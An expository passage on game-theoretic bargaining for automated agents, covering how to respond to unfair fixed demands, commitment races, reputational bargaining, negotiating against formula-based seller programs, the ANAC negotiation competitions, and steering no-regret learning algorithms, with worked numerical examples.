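The agent also has to know how much the other side stands to gain. For the lamp at $87, a fair price of $75 would earn the shop $15, and the actual price earns it $27, so the customer should accept slightly less than 15/27, or 5/9, of the time. A customer who wrongly thinks the lamp cost the shop $75 would consider a gain of $7.50 each fair and accept up to 7.50/12, or 62.5%, of the time. The shop would then expect 0.625 × $27 = $16.88 from the high price, more than the $15 it would earn from the fair one. A customer with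 no idea of the shop's costs would have to refuse a high price every time to be sure of not rewarding it.

The random draw also has to be final. A fixed listing will still be there tomorrow, and an agent that draws again every day with a 5/9 chance of accepting has a 98% chance of buying the lamp by the fifth day. The shop then loses little by refusing to lower its price. A proposer who can improve its offer gains by starting low. If it opens with $1 and moves to $5 after a refusal, it expects 5/9 × $9 + 4/9 × $5 = $7.22. The formula is therefore suited to final offers, such as those from a machine that cannot make a second one.

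### Boulders, landlords and representatives

It would be absurd for a driver to swerve only 55% of the time for a boulder rolling down a hill, or for a charging animal that can't think about drivers. Defenders of the probabilistic rule agree, because swerving doesn't cause more boulders to roll. For them, the right response depends on whether someone made the demand in order to influence agents like the one facing it.

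The same test applies to many ordinary demands for money. A landlord evicts a tenant who doesn't pay so that he can let the flat to someone who will, and he would do this whatever the tenant's policy. A tenant who refuses to pay four months in nine will therefore lose the flat without discouraging anyone. A program that charges $87 for a lamp is as mindless as the boulder, but it can fail the test because its operator may have chosen $87 after seeing that shopping agents pay it.

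If agents accept natural demands but resist designed ones, designers have a reason to make their demands look natural. Against an agent that always accepts a natural rock's demand, a convincing disguise raises the designer's share from $5 to $9, so it is worth up to $4 to the designer. Disguises would lose their value as they spread, because agents would start refusing rocks of unknown origin. But those agents would also refuse some natural rocks, and lose $1 each time for no benefit.

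An easier method is to send a representative who has no authority to concede. Schelling observed that extortionists use thugs, and governments appoint commanders with known inclinations, because these representatives will do what their principals might be unwilling to do. A customer-service worker whose job is to refuse refunds is a milder example, and a refund bot that can offer only $1 on a $10 claim is an automated one.

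As with the lamp program, only the operator can respond to a refusal. If the firm operating the bot never counts refusals, a customer's refusal won't change the bot's demand.

### When neither side adapts

The discussion so far has assumed that the side making demands adapts to the agent's policy, while the agent doesn't adapt to theirs. DiGiovanni questions this assumption in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023). He argues that committing to a fair demand, and refusing unfair ones in proportion to their unfairness, solves the problem only if almost every capable agent does it or the other side chooses its policy as a best response to the agent's. But the agent avoids choosing its own policy in response to the other side's so that it can't be exploited. The other side may do the same and demand $9 unconditionally, believing that many agents will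 pay.

DiGiovanni doubts that AI systems will all adopt the same policy. Two systems with the same decision theory may model a situation differently or focus on different evidence. The best method also depends on the opponents a system expects to meet, and systems with different histories will expect different opponents.

*The Commitment Races problem* describes what can happen when each side tries to be the one that doesn't adapt. An agent that looks only at consequences gives in to commitments it knows about, and makes its own when it expects others to give in. Each side therefore wants to commit before learning what the other has done. The outcome depends on who learns of whose commitment, which may differ from the order in which they committed.

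Agents in a hurry may commit before they have thought enough. In the post's example, two AI systems each resolve to punish bullies severely but use slightly different formulas for a fair division. Each later sees the other's reasonable demand as bullying, and they end up at war. According to the post, software can bind itself more completely than a person can, and it may be easier for software to prove that it has done so. This is the post's reply to the objection that people rarely make or carry out such threats.

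One response is that an agent need not race to commit, because it can later do whatever a wiser version of its past self would have wanted to commit to. A responder that does this accepts an offer of $1 with the same 55% probability whether the proposer committed to it last year or thought of it a moment ago, so committing early gains the proposer nothing. DiGiovanni grants that such an agent could avoid commitments that come from thoughtlessness. But if both sides ignore each other's demands for strategic reasons, they are again playing Chicken with simultaneous moves, and each may insist because it expects the other to yield.

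There are also reasons to expect less conflict. Becoming a machine that makes one fixed demand helps only if the other side finds out before settling its own demand, and the other side can choose not to find out. DiGiovanni himself expects capable agents to mostly avoid catastrophic conflict, partly because a wider range of agents will accept a fair demand than an aggressive one. He denies that a policy of fairness guarantees they will avoid it.

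### How many demands would come anyway

For an agent choosing a policy, much of this dispute depends on how many $9 demands would come regardless of that policy. Suppose every maker would demand $9 from an agent known to accept, and let s be the share of those demands that would come under any policy. The other makers learn the agent's policy and choose whichever pays them more, a $9 demand or a fair split.

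An agent that always accepts gets $1 per meeting. Under the probabilistic rule, makers who learn the policy do slightly better with a fair split, so the agent gets $5 from them. It gets $1 about 5/9 of the time from the rest, for an average of

5(1 − s) + (5/9)s.

This is greater than $1 when s is below 90%. An agent that refuses every $9 demand averages 5(1 − s). Once s passes 80%, it does worse than an agent that always accepts.

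| Share of demands that would come anyway | Always accept | Probabilistic rule | Always refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $1.00 | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| 50% | $1.00 | $2.78 | $2.50 |
| 80% | $1.00 | $1.44 | $1.00 |
| 90% | $1.00 | $1.00 | $0.50 |
| 100% | $1.00 | $0.56 | $0.00 |

Makers who can't learn the policy count towards s, however calculating they are. They include an operator who set a price two years ago and never reviews it, and one who reviews prices every week but can't tell one buyer's agent from another's. For a single shopper among a million, s is close to 100%, so the sensible choice is to take the dollar. If half the shoppers in a market use the same agent software, operators will notice its policy in their sales figures, and s could be much lower.

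Once the other makers have switched to fair splits, every $9 demand the agent still meets comes from someone who would have made it anyway. Refusing then seems to waste a dollar each time, but if the agent starts accepting for that reason and the other makers find out, they will go back to demanding $9. The agent therefore needs to commit to its rule, for the same reason it would need to commit to a threat.

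An agent that can reliably recognise the unavoidable demands should accept all of them and keep the rule for the others. It then averages 5(1 − s) + s dollars, which is at least $1 for any s and $1.20 when s is 95%.

### When the machine may be an imitation

A party that never changes its demand may be able to change it and only be acting like a machine. In a 1991 textbook, Roger Myerson analysed a bargainer who has a small probability of being an obstinate type that always demands the same share and never accepts less. The other bargainer is certainly not obstinate. If both are patient and can make offers often, the possibly obstinate bargainer gets close to the full share that an obstinate type would demand.

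According to *Reputational Bargaining* (Fanning and Wolitzky, 2020), a bargainer rejects a demand only if she expects it to soften soon. Each time it doesn't, she becomes more confident that her opponent will never change it, and eventually she would be certain and give in. She foresees this, so she gives in almost at once. A reasoning party can therefore profit by imitating a machine that makes one fixed demand.

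In *Bargaining and Reputation*, Abreu and Gul (2000) allowed each side to be obstinate with some probability, meaning that it never concedes. Each side makes a demand, and because the two demands add up to more than the whole, each waits for the other to concede. A side that softens its demand reveals that it is not obstinate, and if both sides can make offers often, that amounts to conceding completely.

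The rate at which each side concedes follows from comparing the cost of waiting with its benefit. Let the agent demand a share a and the counterparty a share c. By conceding now, the agent gets 1 − c. If its rate of impatience is r(agent), waiting costs it r(agent) × (1 − c) per day. If the counterparty concedes at rate λ(counterparty) per day, waiting brings a chance of getting a instead of 1 − c, a gain of a + c − 1. The agent must be indifferent between conceding and waiting, because otherwise it would either concede at once or wait longer, so

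λ(counterparty) = r(agent) × (1 − c)/(a + c − 1).

By the same reasoning,

λ(agent) = r(counterparty) × (1 − a)/(a + c − 1).

One side's rate of conceding thus depends on the other side's impatience. A side that makes a greedier demand concedes at a lower rate, because its opponent has less to lose by waiting.

Only reasoning parties concede, so every day without a concession makes it likelier that both sides are obstinate. If a party starts with probability z of being obstinate and does not concede at the outset, that probability reaches 100% after −ln(z)/λ days. Both sides' probabilities must reach 100% on the same day, because a reasoning party that knew its opponent was obstinate would give in immediately. To catch up, the side that would take longer must concede at the start with some probability. Levin (2006) treats this time as a measure of a bargainer's weakness in *Bargaining and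 Reputation*, a set of lecture notes on the model.

Suppose the counterparty demands $9 of the $10 and the agent demands $5. Delay costs each of them 10% a day, and each has a 5% chance of being obstinate. Then

λ(counterparty) = 0.1 × 0.1/0.4 = 0.025 per day

λ(agent) = 0.1 × 0.5/0.4 = 0.125 per day.

The agent would need 24 days to establish that it is obstinate and the counterparty would need 120, so the counterparty is the weaker side. It concedes at once with probability 1 − 0.05 × e^(0.025 × 24), or about 91%. A reasoning counterparty gains nothing by imitating the $9 machine, because it can expect no more than the $5 it gets by conceding. If the counterparty does not concede at once, the chance that it is obstinate rises from 5% to 55%.

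The result changes if machines that really are fixed at $9 are common. If the agent's own chance of being obstinate is still 5%, the agent becomes the weaker side once more than 55% of counterparties demanding $9 are really obstinate. At 60%, it concedes immediately with probability 36%. If the counterparty is certain to be a fixed-demand machine, waiting gains nothing, and the agent again has to decide only whether to take the $1.

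An agent's reputation for obstinacy can matter even when it is very small. If there is a 5% chance that the counterparty is obstinate, the agent remains the stronger side even if the chance that it is obstinate itself is one in a million. If the agent's chance is exactly zero, Myerson's result applies, and a patient counterparty that might be obstinate gets close to $9. An AI agent that lets others read its code could reduce its chance to zero by showing that it always recalculates and never holds to a fixed demand.

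Abreu and Gul also found that delay disappears as obstinate bargainers become very rare on both sides. Each side's share then depends on its patience relative to the other's, provided there are obstinate types with many different demands to imitate. Two equally patient bargainers split the $10 evenly, and one who is twice as impatient as the other gets a third.

Imitating an obstinate machine can be pointless when the other side has an alternative elsewhere. Fanning and Wolitzky describe a result by Compte and Jehiel in which either side can leave for something better than an obstinate opponent's offer but worse than an ordinary bargain. An agent that could gain $2 at another shop would leave once it was convinced that it faced a machine demanding $9. Pretending to be such a machine would drive the agent away, so reasoning parties don't pretend. The result is weaker when obstinate types with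 moderate demands are also common, because a moderate demand may leave the agent more than it could get elsewhere.

In *Bargaining and reputation*, Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer tested the Abreu–Gul model in the laboratory. Participants faced either another person or a computer with a fixed demand, without knowing which. They made the computer's demand more often than participants who knew they were always facing people. But many still asked for an equal split, and agreement took longer than the theory predicts. When Heggedal and colleagues added outside options to a similar experiment, participants imitated aggressive computers less, but they also left the bargaining too often, so it was no more efficient overall.

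Fixed-demand machines may persist partly because they are simple to run. Fanning and Wolitzky describe an evolutionary model by Abreu and Sethi in which bargainers who reason incur a small penalty for their sophistication. Because of this penalty, every stable population includes some obstinate types, which never change their demand. If one of these types demands more than half, another demands exactly the remainder.

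## Negotiating with a program that concedes by a formula

Many automated sellers lower their price as talks go on. An agent that knows how such a program concedes can pay much less than one that takes the first offer.

The standard design comes from Faratin, Sierra and Jennings's *Negotiation Decision Functions for Autonomous Agents* (1998). They based it on British Telecom's process for quoting customers a price for a network, in which software agents for different departments and contractors would bargain over price, timing and quality. Each agent has a range of values it can accept and calculates its offers with *tactics*, formulas that each use one kind of input, such as the time or the other side's offers.

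### Conceding by the clock

A time-dependent tactic moves from an opening offer to the program's limit by a deadline. For a seller whose range runs from a floor F to a top price M, the price at time t is

price(t) = F + (1 − α(t)) × (M − F)

α(t) = κ + (1 − κ) × (t/T)^(1/β).

T is the deadline, and κ is the share of the range that the program gives up in its opening offer, so a program with κ = 0 opens at M. The exponent depends on β. If β is 1, the price falls in a straight line, as it does with the lamp seller from the first section. If β is below 1, the program barely lowers its price until the deadline is close and then lowers it quickly, which Faratin and colleagues call a Boulware tactic. If β is above 1, the program makes most of its concessions early and is a Conceder.

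The program accepts any bid that is at least as good for it as the offer it is about to make, and rejects every bid after its deadline. It therefore responds only to the agent's current bid. The agent's earlier bids, messages and announced deadlines do not affect the program's next offer.

### Conceding by counting or copying

Resource-dependent tactics concede as a resource runs out. In one version, the program treats a long exchange as a reason to settle. With a single buyer and no initial concession (κ = 0), the program concedes a share α = e^(−μ/L) of its price range, where L is the number of messages so far and μ is a constant. If μ is 5 and the range is $60 to $100, the price is $85.28 after 5 messages, $75.74 after 10 and $68.85 after 20. The agent can lower this price just by continuing to reply.

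Behaviour-dependent tactics copy the other side's concessions. If the agent raises its bid by $2, an absolute version cuts the price by $2, give or take a small random amount that helps the program avoid getting stuck. A relative version copies the percentage change, and an averaged version uses the change over several past offers. All of them respond to changes in the agent's bids, but not to what the agent says about those bids.

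| Tactic | What it registers | What happens if the agent repeats the same low bid |
|---|---|---|
| Time-dependent | The current bid, only to decide whether to accept | The price falls on schedule |
| Resource-dependent (message count) | The current bid and the number of messages | The price falls with each exchange |
| Behaviour-dependent | The current bid and changes in past bids | The price stays where it is |

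A program can also mix tactics. Suppose its current price is $100, and it gives its time-based formula three times the weight of copying the buyer's concessions. If the time-based formula gives $96 and the buyer hasn't moved, copying keeps the price at $100, so the program asks 0.75 × 96 + 0.25 × 100 = $97. That is a dollar more than the time-based formula alone would give, because the buyer didn't concede.

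Faratin and colleagues played nine groups of tactics against one another in 200 randomly generated price negotiations, once with long deadlines and once with short ones. Tactics that conceded in a roughly straight line came out ahead with both kinds of deadline, and the copying tactics also did well in both. The researchers had expected Boulware tactics to do best with long deadlines, but these reached far fewer deals than the others, though they got good prices when they did reach one. When each message carried a charge, Boulware did worse than Conceder because it took so many messages to finish. The message-counting tactics did badly under short deadlines if they overestimated the time available. All the negotiations were between scripted programs, and none inferred its opponent's formula.

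### Working out the rule from the first offers

An agent should first find out whether the program is copying its concessions. Sierra, Faratin and Jennings, in *A Service-Oriented Negotiation Model between Autonomous Agents*, suggest making a few random offers and looking at the replies. Suppose a buyer bids $40, $45, $45 and $52. A program that opened at $100 and copies concessions dollar for dollar replies with $100, $95, $95 and $88. A program that concedes on a schedule might reply with $100, $96, $92 and $88. The buyer loses little by testing a program of the second kind, because its price keeps falling during the test.

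If the program bases its concessions on time, the next step is to estimate β. In the formula above, the total price cut after t rounds is proportional to t^(1/β), so dividing the total cut after two rounds by the cut after one gives 2^(1/β). A ratio of 2 means β is 1 (a straight line), a ratio of 4 means β is 0.5, and a ratio of about 1.4 means β is 2.

Real prices may be less tidy. Suppose a buyer thinks a seller is equally likely to be falling in a straight line from $100 to $60 over ten rounds or to be covering the same range with a β of 0.5. The two formulas predict $96 and $99.60 for round 1, and $92 and $98.40 for round 2. The program also adds normally distributed noise to each price, with a standard deviation of $2. If the price in round 1 is $97, it misses the straight-line forecast by $1 and the other by $2.60. By Bayes' rule, the odds on the straight line are then

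e^((2.6² − 1²)/(2 × 2²)) = e^0.72 = 2.05 to 1,

or 67%. If the price in round 2 is $93, the misses are $1 and $5.40, which multiplies the odds by about 34 and raises the probability to 99%.

The floor and the deadline are harder to estimate. A price that falls by $4 a round could reach its floor at $80 in round 5, $60 in round 10 or $40 in round 15, and the first few offers would be identical. The same is true of curved schedules, because changing the floor and the deadline together can leave the early prices unchanged. An agent has to get these numbers from elsewhere, such as earlier purchases from the same program, a published closing time or what the item costs to make. If it thinks that floors of $80 and $60 are equally likely, the offers won't help it decide between them until round 6, when a price of $76 would rule out $80.

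### Choosing when to buy

Suppose a seller program offers a projector at $100 in round 0 and lowers the price by $4 a round until it reaches $60 in round 10. The buyer values the projector at $120 and keeps 90% of its surplus with each round of delay, so buying in round t is worth

(20 + 4t) × 0.9^t.

The buyer's discounted surplus is $20 in round 0 and rises to $23.62 in round 4, when the price is $84. It is the same in round 5, when the price is $80, and falls after that. The buyer gains by waiting another round as long as its surplus at the current price, before discounting, is below $36. At $36, the extra $4 from waiting offsets the loss of a tenth of the new $40 total. A buyer that loses nothing by waiting holds out until round 10, pays $60 and gains the full $60.

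The best time to buy depends on the shape of the schedule. The table gives the price and, in brackets, what buying is worth to the impatient buyer.

| Round | Boulware, β = 0.5 | Straight line, β = 1 | Conceder, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100.00 ($20.00) | $100 ($20.00) | $100.00 ($20.00) |
| 2 | $98.40 ($17.50) | $92 ($22.68) | $82.11 ($30.69) |
| 4 | $93.60 ($17.32) | $84 ($23.62) | $74.70 ($29.72) |
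| 5 | $90.00 ($17.71) | $80 ($23.62) | $71.72 ($28.51) |
| 6 | $85.60 ($18.28) | $76 ($23.38) | $69.02 ($27.09) |
| 8 | $74.40 ($19.63) | $68 ($22.38) | $64.22 ($24.01) |
| 10 | $60.00 ($20.92) | $60 ($20.92) | $60.00 ($20.92) |

Against the Conceder, the buyer should buy in round 2. Against the Boulware program, waiting until the end is slightly better than buying at once, and both are better than buying in between. An agent that looks only one round ahead would buy at once, because waiting from round 0 to round 1 makes it worse off.

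As with the lamp seller, threatening to walk away changes none of these prices, and by actually walking away the buyer would lose a purchase worth more than $23. A binding cap doesn't help either. If the buyer's software can't pay more than $70, it has to wait until round 8, when buying is worth $22.38, or $1.24 less than in round 4. A better offer elsewhere affects only the buyer's decision. If another shop's offer is worth $25 today, the buyer should take it and skip this negotiation.

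The 90% can also represent the chance each round that nobody else takes the projector, for a buyer who otherwise loses nothing by waiting. Buying in round 4 ties with buying in round 5 only if everything goes as forecast, so any further doubt about the next price favours round 4.

Patient buyers need a margin for error too. In round 9, the price is $64 and the buyer's surplus is $56. Waiting one more round adds $4 to the surplus, but the buyer loses all of it if the program withdraws the offer first. The buyer should therefore wait only if it is more than 56/60, or about 93%, sure that round 10 will come. With a β of 0.1, the price in round 9 would still be $86.05. The last price drop would then be large enough to justify waiting if the buyer is more than about 57% sure, though a mistake about the deadline would still be very costly.

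### Bargaining with a program that mirrors

Now suppose the seller has the same opening price of $100 and floor of $60, but copies every dollar of the buyer's concessions, with no random amount. Waiting achieves nothing, because the price stays at $100 if the buyer's bid doesn't change. If the buyer lowers its bid, the price goes up. A buyer committed to bidding no more than $50 will never get a deal. Sierra and colleagues note that two programs that copy each other could negotiate forever if neither has a time limit.

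The opening bid now matters most. If the buyer opens at $40 and each side then gives up the same amount, they meet halfway between $40 and $100, at $70. If it opens at $20, they meet at $60. The buyer can also reach $60 in one step by opening at $20 and then bidding $60 in round 1. The program calculates a matching $40 cut, which brings its own next price to $60, so it accepts. For the impatient buyer this is worth 0.9 × 60 = $54, more than twice what it could get from the straight-line seller.

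A program that copies percentages is even easier on buyers. Each time the bid rises, the price falls by the same ratio, so the bid multiplied by the price stays constant. If the bid starts at $40 and the price at $100, the product is 4,000, and the two sides meet at its square root, $63.25. Faratin and colleagues found that buyers unexpectedly did better than sellers in their experiments, and attributed part of the difference to percentage copying, since a given percentage takes more dollars off a high price than it adds to a low bid. Sierra and colleagues used the constant product to let a time-dependent agent check in advance whether talks with a copier will succeed. A buyer that opens at $40 and can go no higher than $60 will fail against this seller, because the price would still be $66.67 when the bid reached $60.

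### What the negotiation competition has found

Researchers have tested these ideas every year since 2010 in the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC). Teams submit programs that negotiate with one another, usually by alternating offers until a deadline. Many entrants use opponent modelling, which means estimating the other side's preferences, limits or strategy from its offers. Baarslag's *Learning about the opponent in automated bilateral negotiation* surveys these methods and sorts them by learning technique.

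The early entrants fell into groups much like the tactics above. *Intra-Team Strategies for Teams Negotiating Against Competitor, Matchers, and Conceders* (2016) used a classification that sorted the 2010 programs into competitors, matchers and conceders. IAMcrazyHaggler was the most competitive program that year, but Agent K won.

The strongest evidence against elaborate modelling comes from MiCRO (Minimal Concession in Reply to new Offers), a strategy de Jonge introduced in 2022 that uses neither opponent modelling nor machine learning. According to *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (2025), it consistently beat top programs from several earlier competitions and came second of 15 in 2023. When introducing MiCRO, de Jonge concluded that the usual ANAC scenarios might be too simple to show what sophisticated modelling can do, so its success is better evidence about negotiations of that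 kind than about modelling in general. *ChargingBoul* (2025) describes a 2022 entrant that kept its modelling simple, classifying its opponent with just two statistics and adjusting its bids to suit.

The 2024 competition made opponent modelling the main task. Each program knew how much its opponent valued every possible deal but not the opponent's reservation value. Talks lasted between 10 and 10,000 rounds, with no penalty for delay. Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues (2025), in *[COMP24] The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2024 Challenges and Results*, report that most of the 21 entrants waited until the last moment to act, as the patient projector buyer does. Entrants estimated the reservation value by fitting curves, by Bayesian learning or with neural networks. The winner, Shochan, had an average utility of 0.4051, just ahead of UOAgent at 0.4038. Shochan adapted to both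 its opponent and the type of scenario. Where concessions helped the opponent more than they hurt Shochan, it conceded over time instead of holding out to the end.

In the 2025 main league, one program negotiated with several others in turn, and its payoff depended on the combination of deals it made. A job hunter, for example, counted only the best offer it collected. *[COMP25] The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2025 Challenges and Results* (Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues, 2026) reports that two programs, RUFL and SAC Agent, shared first place with a score of 0.399. RUFL searched a tree of possible future deals and weighed each by its likelihood. SAC Agent ignored future deals and used a time-dependent concession formula from the 1990s, with a reinforcement-learning model setting how fast it conceded.

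ANAC also runs a supply-chain league, in which programs manage factories and negotiate with many suppliers and customers at once. In both 2024 and 2025, the winners relied on rules of thumb about costs and stock and modelled their opponents little or not at all. In the simpler track in 2024, CautiousOneShotAgent won with a score of 1.088, while DistRedistAgent, which did consider opponent modelling, scored 1.080. The 2024 winner was still the top performer a year later, at 1.0915, although the new entrants could study its code. These results suggest that in a crowded market, an agent should get its own costs and quantities right before it studies its opponents, but the margins are too small to show that modelling is useless.

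The 2026 competition, which ended in August, rewarded programs for misleading their opponents. According to the call for entries from the Automated Negotiation League (ANL), each pair of programs split an extra point based on which had better fooled the other's opponent model. ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League* (2026) includes a frozen leaderboard of 25,600 negotiations, separate from the official final standings. ChangAgent leads it with 5,154 points, AgentNexus_2.0 is second with 5,092, and the organisers' default program is last with 1,245. ANAC (2026) expects to run the same leagues in 2027, plus a new one in which a program and a person negotiate as a team.

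### Wrong deadlines, mistaken rules and operators who react

Deadlines cause the most expensive mistakes. Sierra and colleagues proved that two time-dependent programs always reach a deal if their ranges overlap and they have the same deadline, because both offer their limit at the end. If one deadline is earlier, a deal is no longer guaranteed. Suppose the patient projector buyer has reached round 5, when the price is $80, and thinks there is a 50% chance that the program will withdraw after that round. Buying now is worth $40, while waiting is worth 0.5 × 60 = $30. Waiting is worth more only if the buyer is more than two thirds sure that the talks will continue to round 10.

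An agent can also mistake one rule for another. If the impatient buyer takes a copying program for one that follows the clock and repeats a low bid until round 5, the price will still be $100. Buying then is worth $11.81, compared with $20 at the start. The buyer loses less by making the opposite mistake. If it opens at $20 and bids $60 in round 1, the clock program refuses, but the price falls to $96 anyway. It therefore makes sense to test for copying first. A deceptive program could also fake its first few offers, for example by cutting its price by $4 a round and then stopping at $84. An impatient buyer that waited for $80 would get a surplus worth $21.26 in round 5, instead of the $23.62 it passed up in round 4.

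Even a correct model of the seller's rule works only until the operator changes the rule. If the projector seller's operator notices that impatient buyers pay $80 or $84 and patient ones $60, it could lower β from 1 to 0.5 and raise the floor to $65. Waiting until round 10 would then be worth $19.18 to the impatient buyer, less than the $20 from buying immediately, and no round in between would be better. An impatient buyer that knows the new rule would therefore pay the full $100. Patient buyers would still wait, but they would pay $5 more.

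A regular customer may do better by not always waiting for the lowest price. Suppose a patient buyer needs one projector a week for a year. The operator will keep the program as it is if the buyer pays $80 each time, but will eventually switch to a fixed price of $90 if the buyer always waits for $60. Paying $80 gives the buyer a surplus of $40 a week. Always waiting gives it $60 a week before the switch and $30 a week afterwards. Over the year, waiting is better only if the operator takes at least 18 weeks to react. A buyer that buys too little to affect the operator's figures has no such reason to pay more than the lowest price. Either kind of buyer should compare the first offers with its forecast at every purchase. If it expected $96 and $92 but sees $99.60 and $98.40, the schedule has probably changed and the old plan for when to buy no longer applies.

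## Influencing a counterparty that learns from past rounds

The projector seller's operator might take weeks to notice that patient buyers always wait for the lowest price. A learning program adjusts by itself, tracking what its own moves have earned and favouring the ones that did well. It can do this without modelling how the agent thinks. If the agent behaves the same way every round, some of the program's moves earn more than others, and the program gradually shifts towards the best of them. Consistent behaviour can therefore influence the program as a commitment would, even if nothing binds the agent to it.

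In Conitzer's small game from the first section, the learner gets 1 if it plays Left against Up or Right against Down, and nothing otherwise. The agent gets 3 from Up and 2 from Down when the learner plays Right, but only 1 and 0 when it plays Left. If the agent plays Down at random 60% of the time, the learner averages 0.6 a round from Right and 0.4 from Left. Once the learner has mostly switched to Right, the agent averages 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 2 = 2.4, close to its Stackelberg value of 2.5, the most it could get by committing first.

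### Three kinds of learner

Regret compares what a learner earned with what its best single action would have earned in every round, against the same moves by the other side. Over T rounds,

regret per round = (best single action's total − learner's total) / T.

A no-regret learner is an algorithm whose regret per round shrinks towards zero as T grows, whatever the other side does.

Always playing the action with the highest total payoff so far does not guarantee low regret. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) gives an example in which the leading action always has a payoff of zero in the next round. The learner gets nothing, although either action alone would have had a positive payoff in about half the rounds. Randomising avoids this problem. Exponential weights, a standard algorithm, raises an action's weight each time it does well and picks actions with probability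 proportional to their weights. With k actions, T rounds and payoffs between 0 and 1, a well-tuned version has an expected regret per round of at most 2√(ln k/T). For two actions and 10,000 rounds, that is about 0.017.

Exponential weights is also a mean-based learner, so it rarely plays an action whose total payoff is well behind another's. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) defines this precisely. Over a game of T rounds, the learner plays an action with probability at most γ, a small number, whenever that action's total trails another's by more than γT. Old rounds count as much as recent ones, and anyone who knows the totals can predict the next move fairly well.

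No-swap-regret learners meet a stricter standard. Each action a learner plays has a best replacement, which is the action that would have earned the most in the rounds where the learner played the original. Swap regret is the total earnings the learner missed by not making these replacements, and a no-swap-regret learner keeps the per-round average of that total close to zero in a long game. Blum and Mansour showed how to build such a learner from any no-regret algorithm.

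### What steady play guarantees

Deng and colleagues proved that an agent facing any no-regret learner can bring its average payoff as close as it likes to its Stackelberg value, given enough rounds. The agent plays the mixture it would have committed to, shifted slightly so that the learner's intended reply beats every other reply by a clear margin. Each wrong reply then adds to the learner's regret. Because the learner's regret per round must shrink toward zero, the share of wrong replies must too. The proof assumes that the learner has no action that some mixture of its other actions always matches or beats.

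The size of the margin matters in a game of limited length. In the example above, the 40–60 mixture makes Right better than Left by 0.2 a round. If the learner uses exponential weights for 10,000 rounds, its average regret is at most 0.017 a round, so it can play Left in at most 0.017/0.2, or about 8%, of them. Each of those rounds lowers the agent's payoff by 2 points, so its guaranteed average is about 2.23. A 49–51 mixture would earn 2.49 from a learner that always played Right, but the margin is only 0.02. The learner could then play Left 83% of the time, which reduces the agent's guarantee to about 0.8. Even after a million rounds, the 40–60 mixture has the better guarantee, 2.38 against 2.32. These are worst cases, and an actual learner may learn to play Right much sooner.

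### Leading a learner on

An agent can sometimes earn more by changing its behaviour partway through, as Deng and colleagues show with the following game. The agent picks the row, and its payoff is listed first.

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

In the original, the 0.1 is a small number that shrinks as the game gets longer. The agent's Stackelberg value is 0. If it plays Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best reply is Mid, and the agent loses 2. Otherwise, no reply gives the agent more than 0 on average.

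Now suppose the agent plays Top for 500 rounds and Bottom for 500. For simplicity, assume the learner starts with Left, always plays the action with the highest total, and switches as soon as another action ties with its current one.

| Rounds | Agent plays | Learner plays | Totals for Left, Mid and Right at the end | Agent earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | Top | Left | 50, −500, 0 | 0 |
| 501–550 | Bottom | Left | 0, −450, 0 | 0 |
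| 551–1,000 | Bottom | Right | −450, 0, 0 | 900 |

The agent averages 0.9 points a round, and the average approaches 1 as the 0.1 in the table shrinks. A true mean-based learner changes actions gradually, so the agent loses some points around each switch, but Deng and colleagues proved that this loss becomes negligible in a long game.

The learner earned a total of 0, and no single action played throughout would have earned more, so its ordinary regret is zero. But it would have earned 450 points by playing Mid in the 450 rounds when it played Right, so its swap regret is positive. Mid still looked bad to the learner because Mid's total included 500 losses from the first half.

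The gain also depends on stopping at the right time. After round 1,000, Mid's total overtakes Right's, and the agent loses 2 points a round if it keeps playing Bottom. To repeat the gain, it would have to raise Left's total from −450 back to 0. Playing Top raises that total by 0.1 a round, so this would take 4,500 rounds, and the agent would lose 2 points in each while the learner plays Right. It would lose 9,000 points to win about 900 more.

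Planning such a campaign in a general game is hard. Deng and colleagues described it as steering the learner's totals from one region to another, and left open how to compute the best route. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, showed that no efficient algorithm can always find a plan whose payoff per round is within a small fixed amount of the best plan's, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Their result covers a broad class of mean-based learners and holds even if the agent knows the learner's exact rule and may randomise. Because the result is about the hardest games, planning may still be easy in a particular game such as the one above.

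In a constant-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, the agent has little to gain from steering the learner. *No Coin Left Behind* (2026) shows that the agent's total is at most the value of the game times the number of rounds, plus the learner's regret. *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners* (Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis, 2024) shows that against a continuous-time version of exponential weights, the agent's best plan is to play one fixed mixture of actions throughout. If the learner has three actions and a learning rate of 0.01, the agent's extra gain is at most ln 3/0.01, or about 110 points, however long the game lasts.

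### How a learner can protect itself

Deng and colleagues also proved that an agent facing a no-swap-regret learner cannot average more than its Stackelberg value in the long run. They grouped the rounds by the learner's action. In the rounds where the learner played Right, for example, the agent's moves average out to some mixture. Low swap regret means that Right was close to the best reply to that mixture. The agent therefore earned about what it would have earned in those rounds by committing to the mixture, and no commitment earns more than the Stackelberg value. The same holds for the learner's other actions.

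If the learner has only two actions, ordinary no-regret learning gives the same protection, because replacing Left with Right in the rounds where the learner played Left is the same as playing Right in every round. The switching trick therefore requires a learner with at least three actions.

Mansour, Mohri and colleagues (2022), in *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games*, showed that the stricter standard is also necessary. For any algorithm that can accumulate a swap regret of R, they construct a game in which an agent earns R/2 more than its Stackelberg total. The game is tailored to that algorithm's weakness, so an operator whose program plays only one fixed game may not be exposed.

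The learner's protection can take many rounds to take effect. Hartline gives a game in which, when the agent plays Up, the learner's first action gives the learner 0 and the agent 1, while its second gives the learner a tiny ε and the agent 0. The agent's Stackelberg value is 0. If ε is 0.01, a learner with an average swap regret of 0.005 could be choosing the first action half the time, which would give the agent an average of 0.5 a round. With the usual guarantees, cutting average regret to a tenth takes a hundred times as many rounds.

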